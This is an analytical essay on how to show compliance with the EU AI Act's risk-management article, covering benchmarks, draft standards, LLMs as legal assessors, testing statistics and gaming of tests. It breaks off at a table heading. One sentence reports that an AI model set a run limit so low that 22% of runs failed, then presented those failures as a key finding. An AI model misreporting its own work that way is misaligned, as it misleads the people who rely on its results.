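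A more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, as well as SecureBio, a biosecurity test they had found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Developers also run many specialised evaluations of dangerous capabilities, often confidentially and sometimes with outside evaluators such as METR. Prandi and colleagues deliberately excluded these to focus on the evidence that developers commonly present to the public. But METR has evaluated how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research, a subject that none of the study's 194,955 questions covers. The study gives regulators good reason to be unimpressed by high scores on popular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that testing for loss of control is impossible.

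Prandi and colleagues propose either a new benchmark built around the Code's list or a collection of specialised ones. They want more of the tests to use simulated environments, since a fixed list of questions can't reveal much about a model that acts on its own. Better coverage would help, but a developer with a thorough hacking benchmark would still have to decide how many of the tasks an acceptably safe model may solve.

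### Questions in place of scores

Another way to make the Act concrete is to translate it into questions for people to answer. Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to create such a toolkit for recruitment software. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain into a checklist of requirements with guiding questions. The toolkit covers products like the CV company's, which use another firm's language model to read CVs, score applicants and produce shortlists.

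The questions should help a team collect evidence and think critically about whether its design is adequate. Questions suit a word like "appropriate" better than a score does, because the team can give reasons that fit its own product. But two companies could complete the same checklist with incompatible answers.

The CV company might also be unable to answer some of the questions. It is responsible for the finished product's compliance, but the supplier of the language model knows far more about how the model works and what data went into it. If the supplier won't share that information, neither a checklist nor a benchmark can replace it. Punzi and colleagues warn that this gap in knowledge may prevent companies from gathering the evidence they need, especially when the model is closed. Guldimann and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they wanted to test training data for bias.

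### Who can give a threshold legal effect

The CV company can choose a metric and a threshold, and researchers can recommend better ones, but neither can make an authority accept them. A harmonised standard can come close to doing that. The main standards bodies for AI are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. After they publish a standard, the European Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

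Only then is a high-risk system that follows the standard presumed to comply, which is known as the presumption of conformity. Article 40, as the European Commission restates it in its request to the standards bodies, lets a company follow only part of a standard, but the presumption then covers only that part. Suppose a referenced standard required CV-screening software to achieve a ratio of at least 0.90 among suitable applicants, and specified how to label and sample the CVs. Passing an automated test that followed those instructions would be strong evidence of compliance on that point, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why.

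No such standard exists yet for Article 9. The first standard to reach the Official Journal covers quality management (how a provider organises and checks its own work). CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*.

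The standard meant for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Germany's public comment period closed only on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it prescribes a process and leaves each company to set its own levels.

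That process is fairly detailed. The provider's management needs a policy for setting the criteria. One procedure covers the criteria for individual residual risks and another covers those for the overall risk. Separate clauses cover test plans, tests in real-world conditions and test reports. Two annexes provide guidance rather than requirements, one on how to set criteria when a system interferes with fundamental rights and the other on objective evidence for the criteria.

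CEN and CENELEC have a good reason to leave out the numbers, because one standard has to cover every high-risk use. The draft notes that other standards may require specific methods for particular systems, so a later standard for recruitment could specify a fairness metric and perhaps a minimum score.

If the Commission accepts prEN 18228 in roughly its present form, the CV company could benefit from the presumption while using its own threshold. It would have to set 0.90 through the required process, carry out its test plan, and keep the records. An automated test would show that the software met the company's criterion, but the presumption would depend on how the company chose it. An engineer's note that 0.90 "seemed about right" would probably not be enough. An official who thought 0.90 too low could still try to overturn the presumption.

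The quality of the drafting process therefore matters a great deal. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft approved at the comment stage can skip the final formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Under this measure, which they call exceptional and temporary, a standard could gain legal effect before its drafters had answered all the objections, unless the Commission's review caught the problem.

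Outsiders may also find it hard to see who shaped a standard. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is relevant to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry that industry dominates the standards bodies. A process-only standard makes it less likely that industry representatives will write a lax number into the law, but it does so by letting each provider choose its own number.

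The Commission can also set its own requirements, which the Act calls common specifications, and following these also creates a presumption of conformity. It may do this when a standard is late, doesn't match the request, or doesn't do enough to protect fundamental rights, according to a recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces. A minimum ratio set this way would come from a public authority, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted for judgements about acceptable risk. But if a standard is late because the subject is technically complex, the Commission should consider that before replacing it. Fairness in hiring is complex enough that the CV company shouldn't count on an official number by December 2027.

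## Can AI systems judge compliance as lawyers do?

Without an official number, the CV company could ask a language model whether its risk file shows compliance with Article 9. Like a lawyer or auditor, the model would read about the screening software without running it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a human assessment of one system can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500. The paper presents the first open test of whether language models could do this work. The team that built the test includes Marino and Lane, whose proposed Inspector would depend on models being able to do it.

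### A test built from invented documents

Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write some. The model first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. For each system, it was given one article of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15) and proposed "subtle and not blatant" ways to breach it. It then wrote the section of documentation that the system's provider might produce, without comment on whether the system complied. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

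Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and one law student scored the excerpts. Only two of the six listed AI regulation as their speciality. Three of them read each excerpt for about 20 minutes and scored it from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models, GPT-4o from 2024 and nine from 2025, then scored the same excerpts under similar instructions. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

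One excerpt describes software that predicts road hazards from past incidents. Outlying districts have about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the software underestimated the risk there. The provider tried to correct this, only partly succeeded, and added a warning to the instructions. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10, which covers training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a score of 3, with the explanation that the provider had documented the problem thoroughly but not solved it. The annotator who gave the 2 would have scored it lower, but found few clear-cut requirements in Article 10 and wasn't sure what the minimum was.

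### How close the models came

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the annotators. It matched their median score on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was within one point on all but seven. Its average error implies that it missed those seven by exactly two points.

Marino and colleagues summarise such results with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It squares each gap between two scores, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Gemini's squared gaps average about 0.58. Shuffling its scores at random among the excerpts would have raised that average to about 4.2. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, which gives Gemini 0.863. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.849, and its o3-mini, the weakest of the ten models, scored 0.624.

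Several models were too lenient. o3-mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7% below it, while GPT-4o scored 42.5% above it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, its average excess fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Gemini erred more often towards strictness, scoring 30% of the excerpts below the median and 10% above it. Strictness is the better error for the CV company, because a false alarm takes an hour of somebody's time, while a lenient score can leave a real problem in the product.

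### When the experts disagree

The median doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of people on a scale much like kappa's, was 0.651. This means they disagreed about 35% as much as they would have if their scores were unrelated to the excerpts. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

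Alpha can be low even when graders give similar scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Their scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, yet alpha was 0.09. Nearly all the scores fell in a narrow range, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. That explanation doesn't apply to AIReg-Bench, where the annotators used the whole scale, giving 56 ones and 111 fives among 360 scores.

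Much of the annotators' disagreement came from two people, one habitually strict and the other lenient. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers kept their scores to avoid picking annotators after seeing the results. Keeping them also makes the test more realistic, since the CV company can't choose whether a strict or a lenient official reads its file.

The widest split concerned Article 9, where two annotators gave a credit-scoring excerpt a 5 and the third gave it a 1. The benchmark treats the median, 5, as the correct answer, so a model that answered 1 made the largest possible error even though one of the three trained annotators agreed with it.

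The "right" answer to such a case can depend on who was on the panel. Suppose that two thirds of all qualified assessors would give the excerpt a 5 and one third would give it a 1. If researchers picked three assessors at random, the median would be 5 about 74% of the time and 1 about 26% of the time. A provider would want to know that a single official would have a one-in-three chance of giving it a 1, but the median doesn't show this.

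Gemini's 0.863 also doesn't show that it is more reliable than the annotators, who scored 0.651. Gemini was compared with the annotators' median, which smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than another individual. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator comes closer to the others. On 60 excerpts with three annotators, Gemini was an adequate substitute for all three. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none. The best models of 2025 could therefore predict other readers' judgments about as well as a person with legal training, although even this test rewards agreement with the majority.

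Newer models show the same tendency in a different task. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus, grade 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as a panel of three leading models did. On the third, three candidates reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the law. The official grading rules gave 0 to 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but didn't specify which range applied to answers like these. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

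None of the 26 models reproduced the strict reading. Twenty-two scored in or near the majority's range, three scored in between, and only the small GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner. The three leading models all noticed the missing section, so they disagreed with that examiner about how much the omission mattered. Three disputed answers are a very small sample, and grading an exam isn't the same as assessing compliance, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues identify a problem that applies to both. Developers usually choose an LLM judge for its agreement with a panel of experts, so a model that sided with the minority would look inaccurate and they would reject it.

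The word "acceptable" in Article 9 leaves much more undecided than the Thai grading rules did. Hart thought somebody has to take responsibility for deciding such cases, and counting how most readers would decide them doesn't make anyone responsible.

### Perfect consistency under a vague standard

A model may apply vague law more consistently than judges do, which could be an argument for using it. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges chose which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. The accident happened in one state, but the driver and passenger both lived in another. Some judges were given a rule that required the law of the state where the accident happened. Others were given a standard that required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers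 took to mean the state where both people lived.

The judges reached the intended answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached it in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard.

But Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, because the cases and commentary the judges received allow exceptions. One of the two states capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the court had assessed the injured passenger's at $750,000. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the intended answers required it in 46%. Some may have thought the cap unjust and used the freedom the standard gave them to avoid it. If so, the models' 100% score shows that they kept to the most conventional reading, but not that they judged well.

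*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the general danger that a model asked what a disputed word means may simply supply one meaning. A judge would ordinarily compare several plausible meanings, weigh the policy behind them and justify a choice. The CV company might get the same reading of "acceptable" every time it asked and wrongly conclude that the meaning was certain.

Models can express doubt if the task allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer that they were uncertain, and found that they did so more often on questions where human annotators disagreed. Most of the models' differences from the annotators came from this hesitation rather than from an opposite reading. The Thai study and AIReg-Bench both required a single score, but a company would probably learn more by asking a model for the best arguments that its file fails Article 9 and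 that it passes, and for the facts that would decide between them.

### What the file leaves out

A risk file can satisfy its readers and still be false. AIReg-Bench can't show whether models would notice, because its systems are fictional and there are no facts to check the documents against. Marino and colleagues also told the model that invented the breaches to avoid any that consisted of "lies or missing details" in the documentation. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reader recognises a bad practice that the provider openly describes. For example, the maker of the road-hazard software reported that it lacked enough data from outlying districts. A real company might leave that out, and its excerpt would probably score higher as a result.

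A description of a process also doesn't show that the process exists. Suppose the CV company's file says that a committee reviews the list of risks every quarter and can stop a release. A language model can confirm that the file covers review and that the arrangement sounds adequate, but it can't tell from the file whether the committee has ever met. A lawyer who read only the file couldn't tell either, but real assessors do more than read the file. Six compliance experts interviewed by Marino and colleagues described assessment as a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the benchmark involves a single reading of one document.

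An AI agent with access to the company's calendar and release records could check whether the committee met. But a record of four meetings and no stopped releases wouldn't show how carefully the committee had reviewed the releases.

### The checkers on the market

Companies that look online for an AI Act compliance checker will mostly find tools much simpler than the models in these experiments. Of the 12 tools that Tao and colleagues examined, eight are questionnaires, two analyse technical material such as benchmark results or documentation, and two are chatbots. Only the chatbots use AI. The most popular of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

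The tools are better at telling a company which category its product falls into than what to do next. All eight questionnaires and both chatbots cover banned practices and the high-risk category. Both chatbots and the two technical tools, one of which is COMPL-AI, cover Article 9. Only one questionnaire does, presumably because a few multiple-choice questions can establish that software ranks job applicants, but not that its provider manages the risks well.

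To see what advice users get, Tao and colleagues described six AI systems to each of the eight questionnaires and collected the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific writing. Some hedging is proper, since the answer often depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports seldom identified which facts. Sentences with "must" or "should" mostly restated a legal duty without giving a step the reader could take. Half of the questionnaires didn't establish whether the user was the system's provider or a customer using it, although the two have different duties. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may create "a false sense of compliance".

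Newer AI assistants know the law much better. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems on 110 questions about the Act. The best assistant met every criterion for a correct answer on about 90% of the questions, and the worst on about 63%. GPT-5.5 with a simple search through the text of the Act scored 89%, so a company may gain little from a specialist product. Nearly all the answers sounded professional, including the wrong ones, which makes a weak assistant hard to recognise. When the researchers told the assistants that their answers might be wrong, the scores of the better assistants hardly changed.

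People can disagree about the right answer even when a quiz only covers the text of the law. One question asked whether a system that merely organises information or removes duplicates for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The answer key required a clear no, and 45 of 48 gradings were fails, many because the assistant had answered "not necessarily". But the exemption for narrow procedural tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as Virgolin and colleagues note in the background text they gave the assistants, so "not necessarily" seems the better answer. They concede that such failures may partly reflect the preferences of the person who wrote the key.

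### Finding gaps and sorting files

The evidence is more encouraging for tools that help people find problems. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's documentation requirements into a list of questions. Their tool, DoXpert, finds the passages in a document that seem to answer each question and scores how well they do so. They tested it on draft documents for real open-source systems, such as one for assessing credit, and its scores correlated moderately with the judgements of three legal experts. ChatGPT alone did worse, especially on long documents, but the versions they used are now very old. Sovrano and colleagues intend the tool to be used before the lawyer's review, so that the lawyer receives a more complete draft.

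More recent tools adapt the questions to the product. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a tool that uses a system's documentation to derive specific requirements from the Act. For the CV company, the tool might turn the general duty to consider vulnerable groups into a question about 16-year-olds who apply for apprenticeships. An engineer can check that suggestion in a minute and ignore it if it is wrong.

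Checking whether something is present also looks easier than judging how good it is. In the study of human rights cases, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with the human graders 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their scores for how comprehensive it was correlated only weakly with the humans' (0.16 to 0.33). However, nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed about as often, and the narrow range of human scores would weaken any correlation. A better test would remove sections from real risk files and count how many of the gaps each model found.

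Gap-finding will become more useful if the Commission accepts prEN 18228, the draft standard for Article 9, because a model can check for the documents the standard requires without deciding whether 0.90 is the right ratio.

Authorities could use models to decide which files to read first, while officials still make the decisions. Suppose a market surveillance authority holds 1,000 risk files and has time to read 100. A model that ranked them as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the excerpts would probably select 100 files that were much more worrying than a random 100. The authority should still pick perhaps 20 of the 100 at random from files that the model scored highly for compliance, because otherwise it would never discover what the model was missing.

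None of these results would justify letting the model's score decide whether a company complies. If legal readers disagreed about the CV company's file as they did about the credit-scoring excerpt, a model chosen for its agreement with their median score would probably give the file a 5. The company might then stop working on the file and first hear the argument for a 1 from an official who could take its software off the market.

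## How much does a passing result say about real risk?

An official who doesn't trust a language model's reading of the risk file can look at the underlying test results. Suppose the CV company tested whether its software extracts every job an applicant lists, and the software made no mistakes on 3,000 CVs. The dashboard would show a failure rate of zero, but the software could still miss jobs in thousands of real CVs a year.

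### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose the software loses a job from a share p of all CVs. It then handles a randomly chosen CV correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent CVs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to know how large p could be before a clean run of n tests would be surprising. Statisticians often draw that line at 5%, which gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

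| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The company's 3,000 clean tests therefore don't rule out 10,000 failures in ten million applications, though the software may also be flawless. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the limit rises to 0.16%. The same rule is why a tester would need about 300 models to check the approval tool that O'Keefe and Frazier imagined.

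Clean results for several hazards limit their total failure rate more tightly than adding up the separate limits would suggest. Suppose the company ran 3,000 independent clean tests for each of ten hazards. The ten limits add up to 1%, but if every rate were at its limit, all ten sets of tests would be extremely unlikely to come back clean. The same calculation as before puts the total of the ten rates at no more than about 0.1%. That total counts a lost job and a false criminal record as one failure each, so somebody still has to judge how serious each harm is.

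### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied this problem for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

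That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same fleet about 400 years, and about 96 people would die. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their safety, because there are fewer failures to count.

Waymo's taxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, that distance would only put the upper limit on their death rate at about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

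Common harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car does no worse. Unfair rejection by CV software is probably common enough to measure in the same way, and the company can test it on a million CVs overnight without hurting anyone.

The answer also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% level for vehicle components, which would replace the 3 in the rule with 0.7. Article 9 doesn't set a confidence level, so the CV company could cut its testing by about three quarters by choosing 50%.

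### When the tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the company draws them at random from real use. A company can easily break the first assumption by accident. Suppose it made its 3,000 test CVs by taking 100 real ones and producing 30 versions of each, with different names and dates. If the software misreads an unusual layout, it will probably misread it in all 30 versions. In effect, the company has tested only 100 CVs, so the upper limit is 3%, not 0.1%.

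Automated red-teaming violates the independence assumption by design, because each attack depends on the results of earlier ones. So after 500 failed attacks, the company can't divide 3 by 500 and report a failure rate of at most 0.6%.

Unrepresentative tests can be even more misleading. Suppose 10% of applicants upload a scan of a paper CV, and the software omits a job from 2% of scans but never from other files. If the test set contains no scans, the software will pass every test and still fail 0.2% of applicants, twice the calculated upper limit. Another three million tests without scans would lower that limit to one in a million, but the software would still fail 0.2% of applicants.

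Scoring errors also increase the failure rate that is consistent with a passing result. If an LLM judge overlooks half of the missing jobs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2% after 3,000 tests with no detected failures. If the company switches to a new language model, it has to start counting again, because the earlier tests were run on the old one.

### A passing ratio with a wide margin

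The CV company's fairness test compares two rates, each with its own sampling error. Suppose the pass mark is a ratio of 0.80 and the company tests 500 women and 500 men. The software shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 120 of the women (24%), so the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the software passes.

The usual way to find the margin of error is to work with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is:

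√(1/120 − 1/500 + 1/150 − 1/500) ≈ 0.105

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To convert it back from logarithms, we divide and multiply 0.80 by about 1.23, which gives an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.98. So the software may shortlist women at almost the same rate as men, or it may clearly fail by shortlisting them at less than two thirds of the men's rate.

With samples of this size, software whose true ratio is 0.70 would pass about 11% of the time, and software whose true ratio is 0.90 would fail about 12% of the time. A stricter test would require the whole interval to be above 0.80. If the true ratio is 0.90, the company would then need about 1,400 applicants of each sex for a 50% chance of passing, and about 2,850 for an 80% chance.

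The interval is even wider for smaller groups. If the test includes only 50 women and 50 men, all over 55, and the software shortlists 12 of the women and 15 of the men, the ratio is again 0.80 but the interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.53, so the company would learn almost nothing about how the software treats older women.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

More CVs would narrow these intervals but can't fix a badly designed test. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold in real use.

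Even a large and perfectly accurate test can lack external validity. Suppose the CV software gives each applicant a score, and women's scores are on average 2 points lower than men's. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The ratio then depends on how many people the employer wants to interview:

| Share of men shortlisted | Share of women shortlisted | Ratio |
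|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 23.4% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 |

If the company tests the software by shortlisting half of the men, the software will pass a threshold of 0.80. If the company then sells it to a bank that interviews one applicant in twenty, women will do much worse relative to men than they did in the test.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Problems of construct validity recur throughout the review, which sorts the criticisms into nine groups, such as poor documentation, commercial pressure and a narrow focus on English text. The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but don't speak for the Commission.

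One of their examples is a model for finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model was very accurate, but it was recognising the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%. The CV software could fail in a similar way. If most successful applicants in the company's old data came through one recruitment agency, the software could learn to recognise the agency's template. It would then match the recruiters' labels on the test set but score other applicants unfairly.

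Fairness benchmarks have a more basic problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that four of these benchmarks left terms such as "stereotypes" and "offensive language" undefined, so nobody could check whether the tests measured these things. They also cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer even if its biases and other safety problems remained.

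The review can't show how common these flaws are, because it started with well-known critical papers, followed the citations, and generally left out papers that propose new benchmarks. It also didn't examine tests that people score, so it gives no reason to think those would do better.

More recent checks of individual benchmarks are also discouraging. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated one of eight benchmarks "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The sample is small, but a company that picked one of the eight without checking would probably have picked one that Epoch had not verified.

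### When people mark the same work

Researchers can check an automated score by asking competent people to judge the same work. The most detailed comparison so far is in software development. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the code it writes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into such projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

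METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their standards were inconsistent or had changed. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automated scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

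Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as stylistic ones.

Automated tests can also be too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark as flawed, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for such cases in 27 problems and found one. The sample is too small to be reassuring, since the true share could be as high as 16%.

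METR's comparison has other limits. The models had one attempt each, while human developers normally get comments and try again, and the newest model is now more than a year old. METR concludes only that benchmarks should count as one piece of evidence among several.

Epoch AI compares automated and human grading on a wider range of work. Its staff give models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing charts and planning research, and grade the results by hand against the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. The two models also had similar scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, although *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that they had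 different strengths.

Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models, and all six fell short, including the two at the top of the index. The index ranks the models but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for the job. The October averages are rough because that round had only 11 tasks.

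Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. Hong and colleagues stress that work meeting 65% of the criteria still fails the task, because Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who only counted criteria could give that report a respectable score.

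The CV company treats a passing result as a sign that a competent official would accept the product. The same kind of inference was often unreliable in METR's and Epoch's comparisons, though neither comparison was about safety or hiring.

### Why a failure can prove more than a pass

People who favour automated evaluations can accept most of this and still defend them, because the tests cost little enough to run after every change and are good at showing that something has got worse. Suppose the CV company tests the old and new versions of its software on the same 3,000 labelled CVs, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. If it had used a different sample for each version, a one-point fall could easily be chance. Because it used the same CVs, it can look only at those on which the versions differ. If the new version gets 45 wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got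 wrong, chance would produce such an uneven split less than one time in 1,000.

This comparison works even if the test set is not very representative, because it runs both versions on the same CVs. It lets the company find a problem before using the new version on any applicants, though it doesn't show that either version is acceptable. Outsiders can also repeat the test if the company gives them what they need, but many developers don't provide this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to replicate the results.

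Tests are also better at showing a breach than at showing compliance. Suppose an authority lets the software omit a job from at most 0.1% of CVs, and the true rate is 1%. On average, there will be three failures in 300 tests. Software that met the limit would fail three or more times in 300 less than 0.4% of the time, so three failures would be strong evidence of a breach. To show compliance at the usual 95% confidence, the company would need at least 3,000 tests without a failure.

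Part of this difference comes from the size of the breach, since a product only slightly over the limit would take many more tests to catch. Another part comes from the scope of the duty, and no amount of testing removes it. The risk from each hazard has to be acceptable, so one serious, well-documented failure can show that the company has fallen short. To show that it has complied, the company needs evidence on every hazard, including those it hasn't thought of, and on every group of applicants they might harm.

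Reported failures are also easier to check. If a test reports that the software lost a job from a particular CV, an engineer can open the CV and see whether the job is there. That takes a minute and protects the company against tests that are too strict. Nobody can do the same for failures the test missed, because there is no list of them.

A failed test still doesn't prove a breach of the law unless the threshold reflects what the law requires. If the CV company sets itself a target of 0.95 and its software scores 0.93, the target it missed may be stricter than an authority would demand. It would be a bad result if companies set low targets to avoid creating evidence of failure.

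Some of the missing evidence becomes available only after launch. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 self-driving cars could cover in six weeks a distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. Widespread use would therefore be the true test of their safety, but regulators with overly strict standards might never allow it. CV software reaches that scale quickly, and its real users are by definition a representative sample. But applicants bear the risk while the company collects this data.

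Wrongful rejections are also hard to see in that data, because an employer rarely finds out how good a rejected applicant would have been. The company could pay experienced recruiters to read 300 randomly chosen rejections each month. If they found no mistakes in the first month, the company could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of rejections were wrong by the recruiters' standards. After ten months without a mistake, the limit would fall to 0.1%, provided the company hadn't changed the software.

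## Do results hold when developers or models aim to pass?

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to get a particular result. But a company that needs a pass to sell its product has a reason to try, and a language model can learn in training to do whatever scores well.

Rozenshtein objected to O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal by raising Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

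Suppose the CV company's test set still contains too few women with long career breaks, so the ratio is 0.95 on the test but only 0.87 among real applicants. The company sets a target of 0.98. The easiest way to reach it is to raise the shortlisting rate for women without a long career break from 20.2% to 21%, the same as the men's. The test ratio rises to 0.99, so the company seems to have closed three quarters of the gap. Among real applicants, the ratio rises only to 0.91, which closes about a quarter of the gap, and the shortlisting rate for women with long career breaks doesn't change.

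Companies have more reason to game a test when passing it brings legal benefits. A misleading pass on a test used only to find faults mostly hurts the company, which ends up with a worse product than it thinks. But if passing creates a presumption of compliance, a misleading pass is as valuable to the company as an honest one until somebody notices, as it was for the carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. O'Keefe and Frazier would withdraw protection from a company that knowingly manipulates an approved tool, but a company can get a misleading pass without lying, and sometimes without intending to.

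### Retesting until the software passes

Suppose the CV software is non-compliant but has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. This is realistic, since software with a true ratio of 0.70 passed about 11% of the time in the earlier example with 500 women and 500 men. The company makes a small change that doesn't fix the problem, retrains the model, and tests it on new CVs. If it does this ten times, the chance of failing every test is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of passing at least once is about 65%.

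The table also shows what a regulator could then infer from a pass, assuming that half of all products are non-compliant, compliant ones pass each test 90% of the time, and every company stops at its first pass.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a non-compliant product passes | Share of passing products that are non-compliant |
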